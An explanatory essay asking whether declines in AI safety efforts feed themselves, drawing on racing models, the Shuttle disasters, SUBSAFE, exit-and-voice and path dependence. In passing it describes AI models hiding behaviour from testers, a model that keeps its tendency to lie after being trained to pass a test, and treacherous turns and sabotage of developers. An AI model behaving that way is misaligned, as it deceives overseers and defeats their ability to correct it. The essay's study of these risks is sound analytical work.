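# Does a decline in AI safety efforts tend to continue, and when is it best to intervene?

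## What does the claim say, and who disputes it?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Companies, governments and universities do some of this work, and small non-profit groups do much of the rest. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have also published frontier safety frameworks, their own rules about which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. An early and influential example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2023.

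Some of these efforts have since weakened, and people who follow them disagree about what will happen next. Some think that once safety efforts start to go wrong they keep going wrong, so acting early is worth far more than acting late. Others think that failures prompt people to correct them. The answer affects whether people with limited money or political goodwill should use it now or wait until the danger is easier to see.

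### Persistence, self-reinforcement and lock-in

The claim that a decline in safety "tends to continue" may mean only that a bad state persists, as when a company closes its safety team and still has none two years later. A stronger claim is that the decline is self-reinforcing, meaning that the damage causes further damage. For example, the researchers who left may have been the ones who would have objected to the next cut. Another claim stronger than persistence is lock-in, meaning that the bad state has become very difficult or impossible to leave.

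None of these implies the others. A high-interest debt grows faster as it gets larger, but a debtor who comes into money can clear it at once. Extinction is permanent but does not get worse. A road can stay full of potholes for decades because the council fills them only about as fast as lorries make them. Compounding is a reason to hurry only in the case of the debt.

People also mean different things by a decline in "safety". They may mean that funding and staff shrink, that companies weaken or break their promises, that legislators repeal a law or never pass it, or that the AI systems themselves become less safe, for instance by getting better at hiding their behaviour from testers. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a company can hire safety researchers in the same month that it drops a promise, and a new model can behave better than its predecessor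 while the law that covers it gets weaker.

The safety shortfall is the gap between the protection a technology needs at a given time and the protection in place. It can grow even when nobody cuts anything. If a company keeps forty people on its safety team while its models learn to find security holes in other people's software, the shortfall grows because the need for protection has risen but the level of protection hasn't.

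### The arithmetic of a shortfall

One formula is enough to keep the claims apart:

next shortfall = a × present shortfall + u

The carry-over factor, a, is the share of one period's shortfall that passes into the next. Without outside pressure, the shortfall shrinks if a is below 1 and grows if a is above 1. The other term, u, is outside pressure, which is the shortfall added each period regardless of the existing shortfall, for example because AI systems have become more capable. A period can be a month or a year, and the units are arbitrary.

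Start with no shortfall at all and set u = 2. After one period the shortfall is 2 whatever the value of a, since there was nothing to carry over. After the second it is 0.8 × 2 + 2 = 3.6 if a is 0.8, and it is 4 if a is 1 and 4.4 if a is 1.2. Continuing in the same way gives these figures:

| After period | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
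| 3 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 51.9 |
| Eventually | levels off at 10 | grows by 2 each period | grows ever faster |

An observer who saw only the first four periods would report a steady decline in safety in every column, but the sizes of the steps differ. With a = 0.8, the additions to the shortfall get smaller (2, 1.6, 1.3, 1.0). The shortfall levels off at 10, where a fifth of it, or 2, disappears each period and outside pressure adds 2 back. As in the pothole case, the bad state lasts for as long as the lorries keep coming, but it doesn't feed on itself. With a = 1.2, the additions get larger (2, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5) because each one includes a fifth of the existing shortfall.

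The contrast is clearer if the outside pressure, u, drops to zero after the fourth period. With a = 0.8, the shortfall falls from 5.9 to 4.7 and then to 3.8. With a = 1, it stays at 8. With a = 1.2, it keeps growing, from 10.7 to 12.9 and then to 15.5.

Lock-in depends on how much people can do, which the formula leaves out. Suppose that companies and governments, at full effort, can remove 5 points of shortfall per period. With a = 1.2 and u = 2, the shortfall grows each period by 2 plus a fifth of its size, so they can contain it while it is below 15. Above 15, it keeps growing despite their full effort. Lock-in can also happen when a is below 1. If a shortfall of 8 is enough to allow a catastrophe, the shortfall in the column that would level off at 10 reaches that point too.

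This model is crude because it combines staff, promises, law and the behaviour of machines into one number. It also treats a as fixed, when a might well fall as the shortfall becomes alarming. That would be an example of corrective feedback, a process in which a shortfall provokes action that reduces it. In these terms, people who dispute the pessimistic view expect corrective feedback to keep a below 1.

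### The case for expecting repair

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic that developers would build advanced AI safely: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) attributed much of their optimism to their expectations that AI would improve gradually and that people would fix problems as they arose.

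Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, put the chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe at around 90% in his *Alignment Newsletter*, even without extra work by longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). His primary reason was that he expected problems to be fixed, because AI systems would fail in less serious ways before they caused extinction and researchers would learn from those failures. He also doubted that competition would make developers reckless, since racing gains a developer slightly more power at a slightly higher risk of extinction, which is a bad trade for every developer. That argument depends on developers agreeing that the risk is real, and Shah said he would worry more if they still disagreed about it once the systems were powerful.

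The position of Christiano, who works on aligning AI systems with their developers' intentions, is less clear. Bergal lists him among those who expected problems to get fixed, but in the passage quoted in support, he describes this as a common attitude among machine-learning researchers and asks how right it is. According to Shah's summary, he estimates that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could reduce the loss to 5%. Part of the reasoning is that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, or no value would be left. Some of the newsletter's readers reasonably objected that this argument helps people choose which possible worlds to plan for but gives little information about how likely disaster is in the actual one.

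Gleave was optimistic and expected hundreds of times more people to work on AI safety as powerful AI drew nearer. But he also thought that AI researchers, unlike aeronautical engineers, paid little attention to reliability and would continue to do so until strong commercial or external pressure forced a change. He said that self-driving cars, whose risks are very obvious, had a reasonably good safety record. So on his account corrective feedback exists, but only when people can see the danger and someone outside the field can make researchers respond. Hanson, an economist, went further than the others and argued that most early effort would be wasted, because nobody yet had a concrete design to make safe.

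The contrary view in these sources is that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. None of the five interviewees spoke for MIRI, but Bergal's impression was that its researchers expected human-level AI to arrive fast, perhaps in a single jump, and expected developers who hit a problem to have reasons to hack around it and redeploy the system.

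The sudden jump would prevent correction whatever the value of a, because outside pressure would add so much shortfall in one period that nobody would have time to respond. Shah largely conceded this. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI progress was discontinuous, but stressed that he was far less sure of this number than of his others.

Patching is the more interesting worry because it can prevent correction even when progress is gradual. Suppose testers catch a model lying about one kind of task, and the developer trains it until it passes that test. The visible shortfall has shrunk, but if the model's tendency to lie is unchanged, the real shortfall remains and may even have grown, because everyone now trusts the model more. Shah thought this was probably where he and the pessimists disagreed. He believed the field would solve its problems properly, while they expected a "bandaid fix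 that doesn't scale". He admitted that he did not know why their intuitions differed. One reader of the newsletter agreed with the pessimists and described a strong habit in machine learning of trying random fixes until something appears to work.

Bergal observed that much of this dispute is not technical, and that economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge whether researchers stop and correct broken systems. The two leading optimists, Shah and Christiano, had also said that their own views depended partly on nontechnical evidence. Shah thought that historical case studies of new technologies, or a closer look at how AI researchers deal with problems now, could change his mind about whether the field would handle problems by default. Christiano said that one could learn a good deal by watching how well the relevant institutions solved similar problems. He also said that he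 might see evidence in the AI systems themselves, in the form of a treacherous turn that stopped short of catastrophe. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it has a chance to act against its overseers.

These are the views of five people whom AI Impacts chose for their optimism. They spoke when the strongest language models could barely write a page of coherent text. Their views are most useful now as predictions, read alongside what the five said would change their minds.

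### An insider's reckoning in 2026

*Have we already lost?* (2026) is a three-post assessment from within the AI safety community. Its author belonged to the group that first proposed RSPs, and wrote the posts "very quickly" for a writing residency called Inkhaven. Residents had to write at least 500 words every day of April, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *links for april 2026* (2026). The series is therefore more candid opinion than research, and its lists of setbacks matter more than its analysis of them.

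In the series, "lost" means that the community has passed a point of no return, after which doom is both likely and effectively outside the community's control. The author rejects this claim of lock-in. A reader objected to the definition because people outside the community might still be able to influence the outcome. The objection matters because a group of researchers can lose its influence while governments or the public keep theirs.

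The author measures events against a plan that many in the community shared in 2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through company promises to pause if tests showed that a model had become too dangerous.
2. Build AI systems able to double or triple the pace of research, and learn to control them well enough to use them.
3. Put that extra labour into the technical and political problems that people could not solve unaided.

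People had thought least about the last step, and many hoped to improvise it. By 2026 the first step was also in doubt. In *Have we already lost?* the author judges that voluntary promises by single companies are unlikely to hold. Most of the frameworks that followed Anthropic's were looser, many never mentioned withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had since relaxed its own. Meanwhile, AI was improving fast enough that the author could not rule out the near-complete automation of programming by 2028. The more ambitious research programmes, including the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, had not produced large results. The US administration that took office in 2025 openly opposed "AI safety" and had revoked or fought much of what the author had counted as progress.

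The remaining complaint is that too much of the field's talent works at Anthropic. The author estimates that the company now employs more than half of it, weighted by skill, whereas in 2024 it had only the largest share. If Anthropic is wrong about some central question, or if profit distorts its judgement, there are fewer people elsewhere to notice. One reader disputed this by pointing to the many safety organisations outside Anthropic. Another thought the complaint false for policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. A further comment gave a reason it might hold for technical work, which is that most of the worrying behaviour does not appear in the small models that outsiders can afford to study.

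Very little on this list describes a decline that feeds itself. The 2024 election and the pace of AI progress are outside pressures that would have come whatever state safety efforts were in. The research that failed to deliver never provided the protection expected of it. The loosened frameworks are a better candidate for a carry-over factor above 1, if each company relaxed its rules because its rivals had. So is the crowding into Anthropic, if each departure makes independent work harder for those who stay behind. The author argues for neither mechanism. The list is evidence only of persistence, since several bad things happened within two years and most of them have lasted.

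Some of the reasons for hope in *Have we already lost?* are things that have lasted. Hardly anyone who builds AI wants it to kill them. The American public remains suspicious of AI, chiefly because of jobs and electricity, and it broadly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that much of the technology industry fought over. The paper reports that most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still exist and that many have grown, even though promises weakened over the same two years.

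Other reasons were new. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, despite having less computing power, which revived plans that depend on a cautious company leading. Improvised methods of making models behave as intended had also worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, and the author had not seen one try to sabotage its developer's work. That assessment dates from April 2026, three months before the incidents of July, and is now the most outdated part of the series.

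The author is hopeful partly because of corrective feedback, in almost the form that Shah had predicted. In 2024, the author writes, demonstrations of AI risk were mostly academic exercises in which researchers tricked a model into misbehaving. By April 2026, Anthropic was holding back a model, Mythos, from public release because people could use it to exploit weaknesses in software. The author finds people far more reasonable about concrete dangers than abstract ones, so faster progress adds pressure but also makes the case for caution easier to believe. However, the Mythos decision is a single example from the company with perhaps the most safety researchers, so it is a poor guide to what other companies would do. Public alarm also may not push policy in a useful direction. One reader of the series feared that the AI policies ordinary voters want would at best do nothing about extinction,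 and at worst make it harder to pass laws that could reduce the risk.

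## What can make a decline feed itself, and what can stop it?

A shortfall grows by itself only if it changes what people do next. A company that skimps on testing might prompt its rivals to do the same, or get its own engineers used to it. It might also drive away staff who would have objected, or give others a profit to defend. All four effects happen, but each meets resistance. The carry-over factor, a, depends on how strong the effects are relative to that resistance.

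### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about competition into a model simple enough to check by hand. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

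A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A working system is worth e more to the team if the team built it, and systems work with probability s, so winning rather than losing is worth se. The expected gain from reducing safety is therefore εse/μ. But with n equally placed teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction only makes its own system more dangerous. The expected loss from this is ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at complete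 safety if that number is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
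| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by gambling. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

The risk in this table also rises when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, a leader gives up safety to stay in front if a rival is close, but can be careful if its margin is wide.

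Armstrong and colleagues describe the way teams reach these outcomes as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. Here one shortfall does cause another, but the cuts eventually stop. In the five-team race with e = 1 and no information, they stop at s = 0.4, because a team would lose more than it gained by cutting further. The decline therefore levels off, like the column with a = 0.8 in the earlier table, though the level it reaches may still be fatal.

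These results depend on assuming that there is a single prize, the highest score always wins it, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and no court or customer punishes carelessness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the second assumption by adding luck, so that a lead improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. This largely reversed the result about information. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities was less dangerous than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead almost decides the winner. Rivals who learn that they are close cut corners, but those who learn that they are far apart race less hard, and the second effect is usually larger. The 2013 model therefore doesn't justify secrecy between AI companies.

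The model also has each team choose its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of their top speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard does not fall as the gap widens. If both race, their profits grow at a rate α − β, where α is the boost from a firm's own progress and β is the damage from its rival's. If both keep to the pace of safety research, profits grow at only g times that rate. Both firms therefore do better by racing only while the effective hazard is below the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, both firms do better by slowing down once the effective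 hazard passes 10% a year.

Restraint can fail even when it would benefit both firms, because each may expect the other to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low, may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and no longer have a stable mutual race when it is high. Shah's argument against racing therefore works only if the hazard is large. Each firm also has to be able to see what the other is developing. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

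There is less evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players took no fewer unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

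The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, while their own previous choice predicted little. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe choices more likely, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings are exploratory and come from a game in which unsafe development could hurt only the player who chose it. They support the ratchet, since unsafe choices spread from one player to the other, but they also suggest that the decline can reverse, because players tended to return to safe development when their opponent played safe.

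States that fall behind don't necessarily cut corners either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states. In its model, a state that is behind and is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

### What normally stops a race

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they generally don't cut back on safety to get there. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that this is because regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. They thought the same forces acted on AI companies, but more weakly.

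The 2013 model can show how much liability might achieve. Suppose that, in the race with five teams, e = 1 and no information, a winner that causes a disaster must also pay a penalty as large as the prize. Weighing gains against losses as before, the teams settle at s = 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 10%. The penalty makes a reckless victory less attractive, and it also gives a team that would have won anyway more to lose by being reckless.

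But a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the most it can expect to pay is $5 billion. Liability therefore weakens as the possible harm grows, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court left to enforce payment. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap between the harm and what the company can pay, but only up to what insurers can cover.

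Customers can act as a check on declining safety only if they can recognise a safe product. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers of AI systems mostly can't, and that even the developers struggle to measure how safe a system is. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. A firm that buys a coding assistant will notice if the assistant deletes its files, but it may not mind that the same model helps somebody else break into a hospital's computers.

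Shared rules are the remaining option. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power each uses to make its models more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race that hard. The figures are illustrative and can't show that competition is why real companies race.

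The comparison between remedies is more useful. When one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, because they still rush. Gan similarly criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. A shared speed limit would need someone able to bind every serious competitor and detect cheating. Companies can move to another country, as Askell and colleagues note, and governments may hesitate to restrain their own companies while a foreign rival carries on.

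### Drift inside organisations

Safety can also erode in ordinary work, where nobody is racing. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen pictured an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three edges. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond one edge, its staff have more work than they can bear beyond another, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. Both tend to move the work towards the third edge.

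Staff notice the first two edges every day, through budgets and fatigue, but they may not know where the third is until they cross it. A maintenance crew that skips the second of two inspections saves an hour, and normally nothing goes wrong. The crew concludes that the second inspection was unnecessary. Nobody has decided to run a dangerous operation, and each person may know only about their own shortcut.

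*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift towards the edge. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is consistent, but it can't show how common such drift is, because the modellers built it from his description.

Rasmussen's two pressures would exist whatever state safety was in, so in the formula they mostly belong to *u*, outside pressure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, which belongs to *a*. People find something that the design does not allow, investigate it, and decide that the risk is acceptable. If no accident follows, they come to regard the finding as normal and judge the next, slightly worse one against this new standard, which makes it easier to accept.

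According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan also blamed "structural secrecy", meaning that the layers of an organisation keep information from travelling even when nobody is trying to hide it. For example, an engineer's worry is shortened to a paragraph in a report and then to a line in a presentation, and the person who decides may see only that line.

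### The Space Shuttle

Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints in the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but it damaged one on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, so the Shuttle flew again. More damage followed on later flights, and after each review the engineers found reasons to continue. Vaughan argues that most of them were following NASA's procedures, which required them to assess each anomaly and justify the next flight.

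On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold forecast for the morning. The booster joints had rubber seals, which close gaps more slowly when cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

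NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a safety office at its headquarters. This was corrective feedback on a large scale. The new joint worked, but the changes to the organisation did not last as well. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven people died. It broke up because a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

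According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had come off the Shuttle's external tank on more than 80% of the missions for which pictures existed. The original requirements did not allow foam to hit the Shuttle, but NASA had come to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, and managers let the next mission fly before they had decided what to do about it. After foam from the same area of the tank hit Columbia's wing during launch, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. The board found that the engineers had to prove the Shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe.

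The Columbia investigators gave NASA's history as much weight as the physical cause of the accident, according to an executive summary reproduced by Spaceflight Now. They attributed the fading of reform partly to outside pressure. The Shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and managers were trying to meet a fixed date for the next stage of the International Space Station. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* also quotes the board's complaint that NASA described the Shuttle as "operational rather than developmental", as if it were an airliner rather than an experimental craft. The safety office had too little independence to push back, because much of its staff's funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check.

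NASA's reforms reduced the shortfall but left in place the pressures that had caused it, and those pressures then worked against the reforms too. An office that depends on the goodwill of the people it inspects is likely to weaken as memory of the accident fades. By 2003, many managers had also seen years of successful flights, which made the precautions seem harder to justify.

The resemblance between the two accidents is strong evidence that reform can fade, but they don't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the board's chapter on the organisational causes herself. Investigators also study organisations that have had disasters, and many others must have accepted an anomaly, turned out to be right, and never been studied.

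### How the submarine service kept its rules

The US Navy had a similar shock in April 1963, when the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. Investigators suspected that a pipe joint had failed and let in seawater. By the end of the year the Navy had set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that let it return to the surface after flooding. Builders must produce evidence that the material and work for each of these parts meet the standard. A submarine without a certificate may not dive to its full depth.

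Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under the SUBSAFE programme.

Even SUBSAFE drifted. In the mid-1980s the Navy set up an independent office for submarine safety, whose audits found discrepancies. A senior review then found that past success had made people complacent. They were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Challenger explosion, which happened during the review, made it more urgent. The Navy responded by tightening the programme and its audits.

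Even a very good programme therefore seems to drift, and SUBSAFE lasted because someone was paid to look for drift. The people who enforce the technical standards do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, so a tight budget puts less pressure on them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up SUBSAFE as a model for NASA and noted that the Navy rarely granted waivers from its requirements. New staff also learn about the Thresher in training, which helps keep the memory alive among people who weren't born when it sank.

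The Navy had some advantages that AI companies lack. It knew what it was trying to prevent, it could test a weld, and it could keep a submarine in port for another month without losing customers to a rival. An AI company can copy the Navy's independent audits, but the auditors need something they can measure. Otherwise, a certificate may hide the danger, just as a superficial fix would.

### When the critics leave

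Audits and reviews also need people who are willing to object. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how an organisation can lose them. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained, had moved their goods to the lorries. The railways could bear the lost business because the state covered their losses, and the remaining customers put up with the service.

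Hirschman's argument about leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") also applies to staff. If the researchers who care most about safety are the first to resign over a broken promise, those who stay care less on average. The company then faces less opposition to breaking its next promise, so the decline can grow.

The loss can be out of proportion to the number of people who leave. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that when people act only after enough others have, the outcome may depend on a single person. Suppose one researcher in a team of five will object to a bad decision alone, a second will object if at least one other person has, a third needs two others, and so on. All five will object. But if the first researcher resigns, none of the other four will object, although they are as worried as before. In a team with two people who would speak up alone, the loss of either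 would matter much less.

Staying does not guarantee influence either. Hirschman discussed officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them, while the officials could tell themselves that they were doing some good. A known critic may even help others in an organisation feel that they have heard the other side.

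Exit can also strengthen voice. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might resign, especially if that person is hard to replace, and outsiders can learn from a public resignation that something is wrong. In a later essay on the fall of East Germany, Hirschman acknowledged that exit and voice had worked together there in 1989, when the flight of thousands of people encouraged others to protest. People who leave an AI company also have a reason to keep complaining, because a catastrophe could harm them wherever they work. The Nigerian shippers who switched to lorries had no such reason, since they had escaped the bad service. Several researchers who have left AI companies since 2024 have become public critics, and others have moved to companies they thought more careful.

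This only helps if the people who leave are free to talk and someone outside can act on what they say. Secrecy agreements or the threat of losing valuable shares can keep former employees quiet. Even if they can talk, their knowledge goes out of date within months because the field moves so fast. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, describes how companies can lose critics even if nobody resigns. As AI systems take over research, companies will need fewer people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers and less scrutiny from colleagues.

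### Interests that defend the new state

A decline can also give more people a reason to oppose reversing it. Suppose a government drops a rule requiring safety tests before release. Companies plan faster releases, investors pay more for their shares, and other businesses build on the products. Bringing the rule back a year later would cost all of them money, so more of them would oppose it than did the first time. They are also easier to organise than the public, because each of them has far more at stake than an individual voter. This is one form of what economists call increasing returns, where a choice becomes more attractive the longer people have lived with it.

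In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks the belief is false even on its own terms, since leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that the belief survives because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians like a simple story. His examples include March 2025 submissions to the US government in which OpenAI and Google stressed competition in AI, with OpenAI warning about China.

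These examples show that powerful interests oppose regulation, but they don't show that lax policy created those interests or made them stronger. A company would prefer to have no rules whatever the earlier policy was. One of Abiri's own cases also counts against lock-in. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have been close to lock-in, but the ban did not become law. Rules can also create interests that support them. A testing requirement creates business for testing firms, and large companies that have already paid to comply may want their smaller rivals to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh mention that critics of government action to slow AI development make this complaint.

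### The public as a thermostat

Voters can push back against both departures and entrenched interests. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared public opinion to a thermostat in a 1995 article. When a poll asks people whether the government should do more or less, their answers depend on two things:

demand for more = the amount people want − the amount they think they have

If the average voter wants the strictness of AI rules to be 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the law stands at 5, demand for stricter rules is 1. If the government then cuts the rules to 3, demand rises to 3, though voters still want a 6. Public pressure grows as policy falls further short of what voters want, as a corrective feedback must do to stop a decline.

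Wlezien tested this on American opinion about government spending. When spending on defence rose, people became less likely to say they wanted more, and he found the same pattern across a group of social programmes. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), he and Stuart Soroka found similar responses in Britain and Canada, though these varied by policy area. This evidence is good, but it is mostly about spending. A budget is a number that goes up or down and gets into the news, whereas few voters know what tests an AI company must run before releasing a model.

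*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, 2021) concludes that Americans react this way mainly on issues that divide the two parties. People who don't follow policy can still tell which party is in power, and infer from that which way policy is moving. If AI safety stays nonpartisan, voters will lack this shortcut and may not notice that the rules have weakened until something goes wrong. This is another reason public resignations matter, since voters can learn from them about changes inside a company that no law or budget would have revealed.

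Demand also has to reach decision-makers. A majority that mildly favours stricter rules can lose for years to a small group that strongly opposes them, particularly if few people vote on that issue. Agencies also need staff who understand the technology. *Engineering a Safer World* lists a lack of analysts among the common failures of regulators, along with lobbying and capture by the industry they regulate.

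A response strong enough to reverse a decline can still come too late. Suppose that a shortfall of 10 would grow by 20% a year, and that public pressure removes 30% of it each year. If the pressure acts at once, the shortfall falls to 9 after one year and 8.1 after two. But if voters and legislators take two years to react, each year's correction is based on the shortfall two years earlier. The shortfall then rises to 12 and 14.4 before the first correction arrives, and takes about six years to return to 10. For an ordinary policy failure, the correction would still work, though slowly. But if a shortfall of 14 is enough to cause a catastrophe, the correction comes a year too late to prevent it.

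## Do early choices stick?

A late correction is a bigger problem if the original choice has become hard to undo. This is a case of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on early events even after the original reasons for those events have gone. People reverse many early choices without much trouble, but some writers on AI policy treat path dependence as a given. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) lists it among the core properties of complex systems and concludes that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. Whether a choice sticks depends on conditions that the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out in the 1980s.

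### Increasing returns

Arthur studied products that become more attractive as more people use them, such as telephone networks. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he imagined buyers arriving one at a time, in random order, to choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they all also get more from a technology that many others have already chosen.

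Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer gets 10 from the one they naturally prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of the one they choose. While A and B have similar numbers of users, all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead changes hands as it would in a series of coin tosses. Sooner or later, chance puts one technology 21 users ahead. If that is A, a buyer who prefers B gains 2.1 from A's larger following and loses only 2 by going against their taste, so they choose A, as does everyone after them. One technology always takes over in this model, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be.

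An urn experiment illustrates how early chance events settle an outcome. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of another red is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads from a coin. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, so their total probability is also 1/4. The probabilities of one red and of no reds are 1/4 each as well. Every possible number of reds is equally likely, and this is true after any number of draws. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is as likely to settle near 5% or near 95%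 as near 50%.

The early draws largely determine the final share of red. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls, and one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. Red has no built-in advantage, but if the first three draws all happen to be red, it ends up with the majority 94% of the time.

An early lead in this urn lasts, but on average it doesn't grow. From two red balls and one blue, the next draw takes red's share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1/2 with probability 1/3, and the average of these is 2/3, exactly where it started. In terms of the shortfall formula, the carry-over factor is 1. Other rules for adding balls give different results:

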